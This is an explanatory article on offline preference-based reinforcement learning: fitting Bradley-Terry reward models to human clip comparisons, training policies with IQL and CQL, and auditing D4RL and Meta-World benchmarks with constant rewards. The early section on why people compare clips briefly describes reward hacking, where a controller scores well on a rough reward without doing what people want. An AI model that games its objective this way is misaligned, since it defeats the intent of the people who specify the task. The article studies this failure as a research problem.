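# Learning Reward Functions from Human Preferences in Offline Reinforcement Learning

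## How is a reward function learned from preferences without new interaction?

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning trains a controller, say for a simulated walking robot or a mechanical arm, from a fixed archive of recorded behaviour and a limited number of human judgements about which of two short clips from that archive is better. The usual method first uses the judgements to fit a reward function, which scores every moment of behaviour. It then scores the whole archive with this function and trains the controller on the scored data. The controller does not act in the world or in a simulator until training is over.

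### States, actions and a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning models control as a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent is in a state $s$ (for a walking robot, the positions and velocities of its joints), takes an action $a$ (the torques at its motors) and moves to a new state. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each step, and the return of a trajectory is the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The goal is to find a policy that maximizes expected return.

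An agent ordinarily learns by trial and error. It runs its current policy, records what happens, adjusts the policy and runs it again. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes fields where such trials are impractical or harmful. No clinician would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but hospitals have records of past patients' treatment. Trials with robots are feasible but slow, because a robot needs to practice cooking in many homes to learn a skill that should work in any home.

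In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm must learn the best policy it can without trying actions itself, using a fixed dataset of transitions (state, action, next state) that other policies or people produced. If no trajectory in the dataset enters a rewarding region of the state space, the algorithm may have no way to discover that region. Coverage, meaning how well the dataset contains the states and actions that a good policy would visit, therefore limits what any later step can achieve.

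### Why people compare clips

An ordinary offline dataset includes a reward for every transition. Here nobody has supplied rewards, and writing a reward function by hand is often hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough version will often produce behaviour that scores well without doing what people want. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) lists this failure, called reward hacking, among the problems that preferences are meant to solve. Demonstrations can also convey a task, but they require someone who can perform it, and few people can control a body with many joints and a nonhuman shape.

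Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Human inconsistency was not the only problem with scores. In one test on simulated robots, fitting the reward function to the exact total reward of each clip worked much worse than fitting it to comparisons, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much.

Raters compared clips lasting one to two seconds, and a contractor typically took three to five seconds per comparison. Comparisons of single frames provided far less information about the reward function per label. Longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what they were looking at.

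This system, which later work built on, learned online. Throughout training, people compared clips of the policy's recent behaviour, and the system updated the reward function to fit their answers. With 700 human comparisons, it performed nearly as well on a set of simulated robotics tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 900 comparisons, given in under an hour, it taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a task that had no reward function.

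One control experiment by Christiano and colleagues was less encouraging for offline learning. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the policy later moved into situations the comparisons had not covered, and the reward function captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. They concluded that human feedback generally has to be collected throughout training rather than in a fixed batch.

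Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, nevertheless proposed a version with no interaction, which they extended two years later. They pointed out that to show a person a new behaviour, an online system must either run it on a physical machine, which may be unsafe, or simulate it faithfully, whereas a recorded clip only needs replaying. The Pong result does not settle whether this can work, because in that experiment the reward function stayed fixed while nothing constrained the policy. An offline algorithm keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which is also the source of the labelled clips.

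### From labels to a reward function

The procedure first cuts fixed-length segments out of the trajectories and pairs them, at random in the simplest version. An annotator watches both segments and gives a preference label $y$, which is 1 if the first is better, 0 if the second is better and 0.5 if they are equally good. In the 2017 experiments, annotators could also mark two segments as incomparable, which removed the pair from the data.

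Experimenters often replace the annotator with a scripted teacher, a program that looks up the true rewards of the two segments in the benchmark and labels the one with the higher sum as preferred. A scripted teacher can label any number of pairs for free, and researchers can check the final policy against the reward that produced the labels. It is also more reliable than people. The review by Abdelkareem and colleagues describes a benchmark whose scripted teachers are designed to make errors: they choose at random with odds that depend on the gap between the segments, give more weight to the later part of a segment, skip pairs with too little reward to judge, and flip a fixed share of their answers. Two algorithms that did well with a perfect teacher did much worse when its answers became random.

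Human labels can also be more useful than scripted ones. In the 2017 experiments, they usually ranged from half as useful as scripted labels to equally useful. On a four-legged robot, however, they were clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked raters to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

The next step fits the reward model, usually a neural network $\hat r$ that takes a state and an action and returns one number. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the sums of its outputs over the steps of segments $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these sums to the labels. It assumes that the annotator prefers the first segment with probability

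$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

Only the difference between the sums matters. Chess ratings work in the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Training adjusts the network so that the observed labels become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss

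$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,y\log P + (1-y)\log(1-P)\,\big]$$

summed over all labelled pairs.

Suppose the network gives the first segment a total reward of 1.2 and the second a total of 0.5. The difference is 0.7, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-0.7}) \approx 0.67$. If the annotator does prefer the first, the loss is $-\log 0.67 \approx 0.40$. If the annotator prefers the second, the loss is about 1.10. If the annotator labels them "equal", the loss is the average of the two, about 0.75.

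The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of each step in the first segment is $P-y$, here about $-0.33$. For each step in the second segment, it has the opposite sign. Training therefore pushes the score of every step in the preferred segment up and the score of every step in the other segment down, all equally strongly. A single label doesn't indicate which steps decided the preference. That information can come only from many comparisons in which similar steps appear alongside different ones, and from the network's tendency to give similar states similar scores.

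Christiano and colleagues refined the method by averaging the outputs of three networks, penalising large weights to limit overfitting, and assuming that a rater answers at random one time in ten. They added the last assumption because the formula alone implies that raters make almost no mistakes when two clips differ greatly in reward, whereas people make slips at a fairly constant rate, however obvious the answer.

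A more basic assumption is that people judge a clip by its summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, dispute this with evidence that people also respond to how good the agent's decisions were and the state it ends up in. Their alternative is one of several other forms a reward model can take.

Once the network fits the labels, it scores every transition in the dataset, including the great majority that no annotator has seen. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used 15 comparisons from a scripted teacher to score a million transitions from a small simulated maze. The resulting policy came close to one trained on the true rewards, but the maze is an easy case because its state has only four numbers. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From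 Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, warn that with few labels the reward network tends to overfit and generalise poorly. They describe the two-stage design, which trains a reward model and then a policy, as typical of existing methods, though their own method skips the reward model.

### Training the policy cautiously

Any offline algorithm can now be run on the scored dataset. Most of them estimate a Q-value $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. The standard rule, Q-learning, sets $Q(s,a)$ to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If the dataset never shows an action in that state, its estimated value is a guess, and taking the maximum picks out guesses that happen to be too high. The error then spreads backwards to earlier states. An offline agent can't correct the estimate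 by trying the action and observing a lower return, as an agent that interacts with the environment could.

Offline algorithms therefore need pessimism, a built-in tendency to avoid actions that the dataset does not support. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adds a penalty to the training loss that lowers the Q-values of actions the current policy favours and raises those of actions in the data. The paper proves that with a large enough penalty, the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. That true value is defined by the rewards in the dataset, so if a learned reward model has overrated some recorded behaviour, the guarantee does not correct the error.

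Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoids the problem by never evaluating an unrecorded action during training. It learns a second function, $V(s)$, that estimates how good a state is given the better actions recorded there. The loss for $V$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2\Big], \qquad u = Q(s,a)-V(s),$$

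which is an ordinary squared error except that it weights overshoots and undershoots differently. Suppose the dataset contains two actions in some state, equally often, with Q-values 0 and 1. With $\tau=0.5$ the loss is smallest at their average, $V=0.5$. With $\tau=0.9$ it is smallest at $V=0.9$, and as $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the better action. IQL then uses $V$ of the next state in place of the risky maximum when it updates $Q$.

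The last step trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$. With $\tau=0.7$ and $\beta=3$, the settings Kostrikov and colleagues used for simulated locomotion, the better of the two actions gets about twenty times the weight of the worse one. The best $\tau$ depends on the task and the dataset, and *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) describes tuning $\tau$ as a key challenge when no trial runs are possible.

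### Stitching trajectories together

A policy trained with this kind of caution can still combine parts of different trajectories, which researchers call stitching. Suppose one recording leads from the entrance of a maze through a junction to a dead end, and another leads from a far corner through the same junction to the exit. No recording goes from entrance to exit. But the reward at the exit raises the estimated value of the junction, which raises the estimated value of the steps leading there from the entrance. The trained policy therefore follows the first recording to the junction and the second to the exit. Levine and colleagues give the example of a cooking robot that could learn to make onion and carrot soup from records of an onion soup with meat and a carrot soup with cucumber.

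Stitching matters a lot in AntMaze, a group of tasks in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze, because the recordings for the larger mazes include few or no good complete routes. On one version of the largest maze, Kostrikov and colleagues report scores of 0 for plain imitation of the data, 14.9 for Conservative Q-Learning and 47.5 for IQL, where 100 would mean reaching the goal every time. Methods that do little or no stitching remain competitive on standard locomotion datasets, which already contain many near-optimal runs.

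Preference learning can produce behaviour that no recording shows in full, because the Bradley-Terry fit turns judgements about whole clips into scores for single steps, and an offline algorithm can recombine those steps. Shin and colleagues used recordings of a simulated point robot moving between random places in an open arena. One of the researchers compared clips from these recordings, always favouring counter-clockwise motion. The resulting policy made the robot circle the arena indefinitely, though no recording contained a complete circuit.

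In a second test, they used random recordings of a cart with a pole hinged to it. The pole was upright and in view for about 23 of every 200 steps in the recordings, and for about 111 of every 200 under the policy trained from preferences for balancing. In a pilot study, all six participants taught the circling behaviour. In a maze task with a fixed goal, the best variant of the method scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for training on the true reward. The study was small and covered only two simple navigation tasks, but the labels came from people rather than a script.

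### What the comparisons leave undetermined

If the earlier segments with totals of 1.2 and 0.5 each have five steps, adding 1 to the reward of every step raises the totals to 6.2 and 5.5. The difference is still 0.7, so the probability is still 0.67 and the loss is still 0.40. In general, adding a constant $c$ to every step's reward adds $5c$ to both totals and leaves their difference unchanged. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore can't determine this constant, however many there are, and its value depends on arbitrary factors such as how the network was initialized.

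This constant is often harmless, because when every episode has the same length, it adds the same amount to every return and doesn't change the ranking of policies. It can change the ranking when episodes can end early. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world in which each step gives a reward of $-1$ until the agent reaches a goal. A direct route of 10 steps returns $-10$ and a detour of 50 steps returns $-50$, so the direct route is better. Adding 2 to every step's reward changes these returns to $+10$ and $+50$. The best policy then never reaches the goal, even though both reward functions fit the preference labels equally well. In their own grid-world experiments, the usual reward models performed catastrophically until the researchers added a workaround.

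Practitioners set the constant by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to have a mean of zero. They also removed early endings from their tasks, so that a robot's fall brought a penalty instead of ending the episode. In a task like the grid world, a mean of zero still makes some steps worth prolonging. When the rewards are known, researchers choose the constant deliberately. For AntMaze, Kostrikov and colleagues subtract 1 from every reward, as the dataset's creators advised, so that each step short of the goal gets a negative reward.

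Comparisons between segments of different lengths could in principle supply the missing information. If the second segment above had three steps instead of five, adding 1 per step would change the totals to 6.2 and 3.5 and the predicted probability to 0.94, so the labels would depend on the constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited comparisons between segments of every length determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, provided that annotators choose with exactly the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. People probably would not, because someone who watches a two-second clip beside a five-second one is unlikely to add up reward over the extra three seconds.

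The proof depends on annotators making mistakes, so it does not cover scripted teachers that never err. How often people confuse two segments indicates how much better one is than the other, whereas labels from an error-free teacher give only their order. Knox and colleagues show why the order can be insufficient with an example in which an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or gamble at even odds between losing 10 and winning a prize. The agent should gamble if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. An error-free teacher ranks the prize first, the safe action second and the loss last in both cases, so no algorithm can tell from its labels which action is right.

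Some benchmarks don't expose such errors. Shin and colleagues found that on many standard datasets, a policy trained with the same reward at every step did about as well as one trained with the true rewards.

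## Which benchmarks can tell a good learned reward from a bad one?

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the policy it produces. They use it to score the recordings, train a policy on them, and measure that policy's performance in a simulator by the true reward. But performance also depends on the recordings and the offline algorithm, and some recordings lead to a good policy with almost any reward. A benchmark can rank reward models only if a bad reward leads to a bad policy. To check this, researchers train a policy with a useless reward, such as the same number at every step, and see how far performance falls.

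### The main test suites

According to Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, most papers on offline preference learning had tested their methods on D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. Its locomotion tasks use three simulated bodies: the one-legged hopper, the two-legged walker2d and the halfcheetah, which runs on a front and a back leg. The hopper's true reward at each step is

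$$r = 1 + v - 0.001\,\|\tau\|^2,$$

where $v$ is its forward speed, $\tau$ is the torque at its joints and the 1 is a bonus for staying upright. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, but it ends early if the hopper or the walker falls. The halfcheetah gets no such bonus, and its episodes always last 1,000 steps.

Each body has five datasets. The random, medium and expert sets contain runs of an untrained, a partly trained and a fully trained policy. Medium-expert mixes medium and expert runs in equal parts, and medium-replay is the replay buffer of a partly trained agent. D4RL rescales a policy's average return $J$ with two fixed reference returns, one from a random policy and one from an expert:

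$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{J - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{expert}} - J_{\text{random}}}.$$

Papers differ in which version of the policy they score. *SR-Reward* (2025), which learns rewards without preferences, tests the policy every 10,000 training steps and keeps the version with the highest return. This requires the true reward and a simulator, neither of which a real offline learner would have. Choi and colleagues average over the last five versions instead.

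D4RL also has navigation tasks. In Maze2D, the agent pushes a ball around a maze. The dataset is one continuous recording of the ball travelling between random places, and the true reward rises as the ball gets closer to a fixed goal. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot tries to reach a goal, and the score is the percentage of test runs in which it succeeds. AntMaze episodes are long and their rewards are sparse, so *PrefMoE* (2026) averages each evaluation over 100 runs, compared with 10 for locomotion.

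Meta-World is a simulator with 50 tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a box or pulling a lever. It gives a hand-written reward of 0 to 10 at each step for progress, such as grasping the right object, and separately checks whether the arm has completed the task. Scripted teachers use the reward to label segments, but papers report the success rate. Research groups make their own Meta-World recordings, so two papers with results on the box-closing task may have used very different data. Groups also make their own recordings for the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies with tasks such as walking and hopping, where the score is the total reward in an episode.

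### Replacing the true reward with a constant

Shin and colleagues checked 17 D4RL tasks: ten locomotion datasets, two mazes, three datasets of a robot arm in a kitchen, and two traffic-control tasks. They trained policies with the true rewards, with a reward of zero at every step, and with the dataset's average reward at every step. Their published scores average three runs of advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to higher returns than usual.

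On hopper-medium-replay, AWR earned a return of 1045.6 with the true reward and 1127.4 with the constant average. On Maze2D-umaze, a small maze, the score fell from 104.4 to 56.5. To compare tasks, Shin and colleagues defined a degradation percentage. Write $G$ for the score with the true reward, $C$ for the constant average, $Z$ for zero rewards and $U$ for a policy that acts at random. Then

$$\text{degradation} = 100 \times \frac{\max\big(G - \max(C,Z,U),\,0\big)}{G - \min(C,Z,U)}.$$

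For Maze2D-umaze, $G=104.4$, $C=56.5$, $Z=55.0$ and $U=49.5$, so the degradation is $(104.4-56.5)/(104.4-49.5)=47.9/54.9$, or about 87%. For hopper-medium-replay, the degradation is 0 because the constant reward did better than the true one.

Shin and colleagues kept the tasks with a degradation of about 20% or more. Only five of the 17 qualified: both mazes, a traffic-merging task (58%), one kitchen dataset (25%) and the halfcheetah-random dataset (20%). The evidence for the kitchen dataset is weak, because its scores are printed to one decimal place and are 0.3 with both true and zero rewards. On another kitchen dataset, the score was 0.5 with the constant reward and 0.3 with the true reward, so the degradation should be 0, but the paper lists 16.7%.

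On the other twelve tasks, any reward model can look good. Shin and colleagues also trained policies on rewards learned from preferences, using five methods of choosing the comparisons, and rescaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and the true reward scores 100. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, the five methods scored between 94 and 100, and the constant reward scores about 95 on the same scale. In the larger of the two mazes, the five methods scored between 44 and 86 and the constant reward scores below 0, so differences between reward models show up there.

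With zero rewards, no action leads to a higher return than usual, so AWR gives every recorded action the same weight and imitates the data. If the data come from an expert, the resulting policy is much like the expert's. A nonzero constant reward has the same effect when all episodes are equally long, but not when some end early. If one recording continues for 500 steps after a given state and another ends in a fall after 50, a constant reward of 1 gives them returns of 500 and 50. AWR then gives more weight to the actions in the first, so the constant in effect rewards staying upright.

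The hopper results fit this explanation. Using the average reward as a constant beat using zero rewards on all five hopper datasets. On the halfcheetah, where episodes don't end early, it won three times and lost twice. Preference labels on segments of equal length don't determine this constant, so a reward model can do well on the hopper because of an arbitrary constant that it did not learn from the labels.

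However, this audit used a weak algorithm, AWR. On halfcheetah, AWR with the true reward earned 4096.0 from medium data but only 467.8 from expert data, although plain imitation should do much better with the expert data. Removing the true reward does little harm to an algorithm that barely benefits from it, so some of the twelve rejected tasks might pass with a better algorithm.

### Why a wrong reward can be enough

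Li, Misra and colleagues (*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) repeated the test with stronger algorithms and more misleading rewards. They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets and 15 Meta-World datasets. Besides the true reward, they used zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1 at every step, and the negative of the true reward.

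On hopper-medium, the recorded runs have an average normalised score of 44.3, and plain imitation scores 53.3. The algorithm ATAC, which evaluates a policy using a deliberately low estimate of its value that is still consistent with the data, scored 84.8 with the true reward, 94.0 with zero rewards and 91.5 with reversed rewards. Imitation cannot explain these scores, because the policies did far better than the runs they learned from. With zero rewards, the policies stayed upright for nearly 1,000 steps on average, compared with 457 in the recordings and 808 with the true reward.

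Li and colleagues attribute the result to pessimism combined with biased data. Suppose every recorded step has a reward of 0, and a pessimistic algorithm assigns a reward of $-1$ to every step outside the recorded states and actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that leaves the recorded region after 100 steps has a value of about $-37$, one that leaves after 500 steps has a value of about $-0.7$, and one that never leaves has a value of 0. A policy therefore maximises return by staying within the recorded region for as long as possible, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. The same instinct arises with reversed rewards, provided the algorithm treats unrecorded steps as worse than any recorded one.

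Whether this produces good behaviour depends on the data. Before training with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which the hopper or walker falls. Falling then takes the robot outside the data, so a policy that stays within the data has to keep it upright. In hopper-medium, a run's true return was almost proportional to its length, so staying within the data also leads to a high true return.

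Imitating recorded actions one step at a time is not enough, because a recorded action can lead to a state from which every continuation leaves the data. Li and colleagues illustrate this in a grid world with a key and a pool of lava. They cut recordings short when the agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic algorithm reached the key with all three wrong rewards, while plain imitation failed.

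They also prove a theorem that makes the argument precise. It has three main conditions:

- The data include every state and action that the best policy would visit.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough to perform well even if all unrecorded actions have very low rewards.
- The data have a "positive bias", which means that any policy that stays within the data and does nearly as well as possible by the wrong reward also does nearly as well as possible by the true one.

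Under these conditions, the learned policy is close to the best one and is unlikely to leave the data. The remaining error shrinks with more data and more pessimism. Data recorded from an optimal policy satisfy the third condition for every reward, since the only way to stay within the data is to act optimally. The condition fails when there are many ways to stay within the data, some good and some bad.

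The scores below, from Li and colleagues, show both situations. They include IQL because it is the usual algorithm in preference learning. The "falls removed" column shows the true reward after the same deletion Li and colleagues made for the wrong rewards.

| Dataset | Algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
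| hopper-medium | IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay | ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| hopper-medium-replay | IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | ATAC | 47.4 | no falls | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | IQL | 43.7 | no falls | 36.1 | 35.3 | 18.1 |

Results on Hopper-medium don't distinguish a good learned reward from a bad one with either AWR or ATAC. Results on Hopper-medium-replay clearly do with ATAC, although AWR did better on that dataset with a constant reward. The dataset's recordings come from many stages of learning, so a policy can stay close to them while behaving in many different ways, and it needs the reward to determine which of those ways are good.

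IQL's drop from 61.0 to 16.5 on hopper-medium-replay is misleading as evidence of the same effect, because most or all of it could come from deleting the falls. Deleting them while keeping the true reward cut the score to 6.1, which is lower than the score with zero rewards. The halfcheetah results don't have this problem. Replacing the true reward with zero lowered IQL's score by about 8 points on medium-replay and 38 on medium-expert, but only 4 on expert data.

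Li and colleagues also propose a measure of positive bias, which is the best possible return divided by the gap between that return and the worst result among the three wrong rewards. With 100 as the best possible score, ATAC's results give $100/(100-91.5)\approx 12$ for hopper-medium and $100/(100-48.1)\approx 1.9$ for hopper-medium-replay. For testing reward models, the degradation percentage of Shin and colleagues is stricter. It uses the best result among the useless rewards, because if even one of them does well, a high score is no evidence of a good reward model.

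Li and colleagues used the true reward to choose settings for the wrong-reward policies. For each combination of algorithm, dataset and reward, they tried up to four settings, mostly to vary the degree of pessimism, and kept the one whose policy had the best true score. Someone with only a wrong reward could not have made that choice. The proof also covers ATAC and several other explicitly pessimistic algorithms, but not IQL, whose robustness to wrong rewards they report only as an experimental result.

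Switching from locomotion to robot-arm tasks is not enough to tell good rewards from bad ones. For their Meta-World datasets, Li and colleagues recorded 10 runs of a scripted expert and 100 more with random noise added to its actions. They marked success as the end of an episode, which the learner treats as a state where it can stay forever. They cut off failures after 500 steps. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded in 82% of tests with the true reward, 88% with zero rewards and 92% with reversed rewards, compared with 58% for imitation. Without the success marker, every run would last 500 steps, and Li and colleagues say that such data have no positive bias in general.

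### Recordings that require a good reward

Choi and colleagues built datasets for preference learning with these findings in mind. For their medium-replay sets, they trained an agent online with the true reward and kept all its experience, combining three training runs per task. For the eight Meta-World sets, they stopped training when the agent succeeded about half the time. Because they measured success only every 50,000 steps, the final rate varied from 32% for a sweeping task to 78% for pulling a lever. For the three Control Suite sets, they stopped when the agent's return was about halfway to its final level.

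Their medium-expert sets, for three Meta-World tasks, contain 600 runs each:

- 50 runs of the scripted expert on the task
- 50 runs of the expert with the object and goal in other positions
- 100 runs of an expert performing a different task
- 200 runs of a random policy
- 200 runs of a policy that chooses between the expert's action and a random one with equal probability at each step

They also added noise to the actions of every policy.

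A learner without a useful reward cannot identify which of these runs to follow. Imitating all of them produces a poor policy, and successful runs cannot be identified by their length. Choi and colleagues confirmed this by training IQL with the three wrong rewards that Li and colleagues used. Scores are success rates (%) for Meta-World and returns for the Control Suite.

| Task | Dataset | True | Zero | Random | Reversed |
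|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box | medium-replay | 93.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pull a lever | medium-replay | 98.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Sweep into a hole | medium-replay | 78.8 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 0.1 |
| Open a drawer | medium-replay | 100.0 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
| Close a box | medium-expert | 65.0 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Use a hammer | medium-expert | 65.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Walker, walking | medium-replay | 839.6 | 189.6 | 234.1 | 28.8 |
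| Hopper, hopping | medium-replay | 158.0 | 18.9 | 19.8 | 0.0 |

The agent that produced the first box-closing dataset succeeded 46% of the time by the end of its training, but IQL trained on that dataset with zero rewards almost never succeeded. With zero rewards, IQL imitates the whole dataset, including what the agent did before it learned the task.

A dataset can pass this test and still be poor at ranking reward models. With 500 scripted labels, the plain pairwise baseline opened the drawer 98% of the time, so a better reward model could barely improve the score. On the first box-closing dataset, the baseline succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 93% for the true reward, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

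A policy trained on a learned reward can also outscore one trained on the true reward. On a Meta-World task that involves pressing a button behind a wall, IQL succeeded 56% of the time with the true reward and more often with a reward learned from ranked lists. Meta-World's true reward is hand-written to guide the policy through the task, and a policy that earns more of it does not necessarily succeed more often. A higher success rate therefore doesn't prove that the learned reward is closer to the true one.

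The labels also depend on the threshold Choi and colleagues chose for treating two segments as equal. Their scripted teacher compares segments of 25 steps and labels them equal if their total true rewards differ by less than 12.5, an average of half a point per step on a scale of 0 to 10. With a higher threshold, more pairs would be labeled equal, and the labels would contain less information about small differences.

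Another way to rule out data bias is to use the same recordings for opposite goals. Shin and colleagues also used their random recordings of the cart and pole to train one policy from preferences for clockwise spinning and another from preferences for anticlockwise spinning. In the recordings, the pole was in view and spinning in each direction for about 72 of every 200 steps. The clockwise policy raised this to 128 steps and the anticlockwise policy to 190. A constant reward would produce the same policy for both goals, so it could not succeed at both.

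### What papers from 2025 and 2026 use

*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the Meta-World datasets of Choi and colleagues on the grounds that random or constant rewards do not work on them.

However, researchers still use the older locomotion datasets. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the medium-replay and medium-expert sets from D4RL and Meta-World recordings from an earlier paper. *PrefMoE* uses locomotion, AntMaze and Meta-World, with IQL as its offline algorithm. Neither Shin and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested AntMaze, so their results don't show how well a constant reward would do there.

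*OPRIDE* (2026) reports results on Meta-World, locomotion and the kitchen tasks, but its Meta-World comparison includes only preference-learning methods, with no constant reward. On walker2d-medium, it lists scores between 70.6 and 72.7 for four methods, while Li and colleagues got 72.0 from IQL with random rewards. The four methods differ more on hopper-medium-expert, from 57.7 to 92.3, but Li and colleagues got 94.5 there from IQL with reversed rewards. The comparison is rough because the training setups may differ, but it suggests that neither set of scores is good evidence about the learned rewards. A run with a constant reward in the same setup would settle whether they are.

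When a Meta-World paper does not test a constant reward as a control, a reader can use the wrong-reward scores from Choi and colleagues instead, but only if the paper uses their recordings. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its method with five other preference-learning methods on eight Meta-World tasks but does not include a constant reward. *PAWS* (2026) uses a modified simulator that randomises the goal and the arm's starting position and gives the agent the target's position, so the wrong-reward scores for the original tasks do not apply.

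*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also makes its own Meta-World recordings, from scripted policies of varying quality, but it tests the reward model directly as well. It sets aside 100 labelled pairs of segments for each of three training tasks and one new task, and measures how often the learned reward ranks a pair correctly. The survival instinct cannot affect this test because no policy is involved. A constant reward would fail the test because it would rate every pair of equal-length segments as a tie.

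## What form should the reward model take?

A preference label applies to a whole segment, but an offline algorithm needs a reward for every step. The labels alone often don't determine how to divide credit among the steps, a problem known as credit assignment. Suppose a robot arm can reach towards an object, grasp it or stay idle, and an annotator prefers the segment "reach, grasp" to "idle, idle". One reward function gives 2 for grasping and 0 for everything else, while another gives 2 for reaching and 0 for everything else. Under both, the segments total 2 and 0, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.88 and the loss is the same. But under the second function, reaching twice earns 4 while reaching and grasping earns 2, so a policy trained on it would keep reaching towards the object instead of grasping it.

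A comparison of "reach, reach" with "reach, grasp" would rule out the second function. A dataset with a few hundred labels lacks many such comparisons, so more than one reward function can fit it, and the design of the reward model influences which one training finds.

### One score per step

*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* plots the rewards that a per-step network, the plain pairwise baseline, predicts along segments of the Meta-World box-closing task. The predicted rewards are almost flat, unlike the true rewards.

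The paper attributes this to the loss, which it says stops pushing two segments apart once the preferred one has the higher total. In fact the push only weakens as the gap grows, but small differences per step add up. In a segment of 25 steps, a lead of 0.2 per step gives a total gap of 5 and a predicted probability of 0.993, so the loss is already close to zero. The network can therefore fit a label by scoring every step of the preferred segment slightly higher, without identifying the step that mattered.

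### Adding history and weights

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, dropped two assumptions of the baseline: that a step's reward depends only on the current state and action, and that every step counts equally. Their model replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula with

$$S(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t,$$

where $H$ is the length of the segment, the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on all steps up to $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment.

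The network is a transformer, which processes a sequence by computing how much attention each element should pay to the others. Its main part looks only backwards, so its output at step $t$ summarises the segment so far. A final layer turns each output into a reward $\hat r_t$ and two vectors, a query $q_t$ and a key $k_t$. The weight of a step is the average attention it receives from all steps in the segment:

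$$w_t=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{H}e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}.$$

The weights add up to 1. They peaked when the robot turned towards the goal in one segment from the largest AntMaze maze, and when it flipped over in another.

However, the method uses the weights only to fit the labels. To assign rewards to the dataset, it gives the network the last $H$ steps and uses $\hat r_t$ without the weight. A step with a reward of 10 and a weight of 0.01 therefore adds 0.1 to the score fitted to the labels, but 10 to the return that the policy maximises. The policy and value functions in the main experiments also receive only the current state, so they cannot distinguish two histories that the reward model scores differently.

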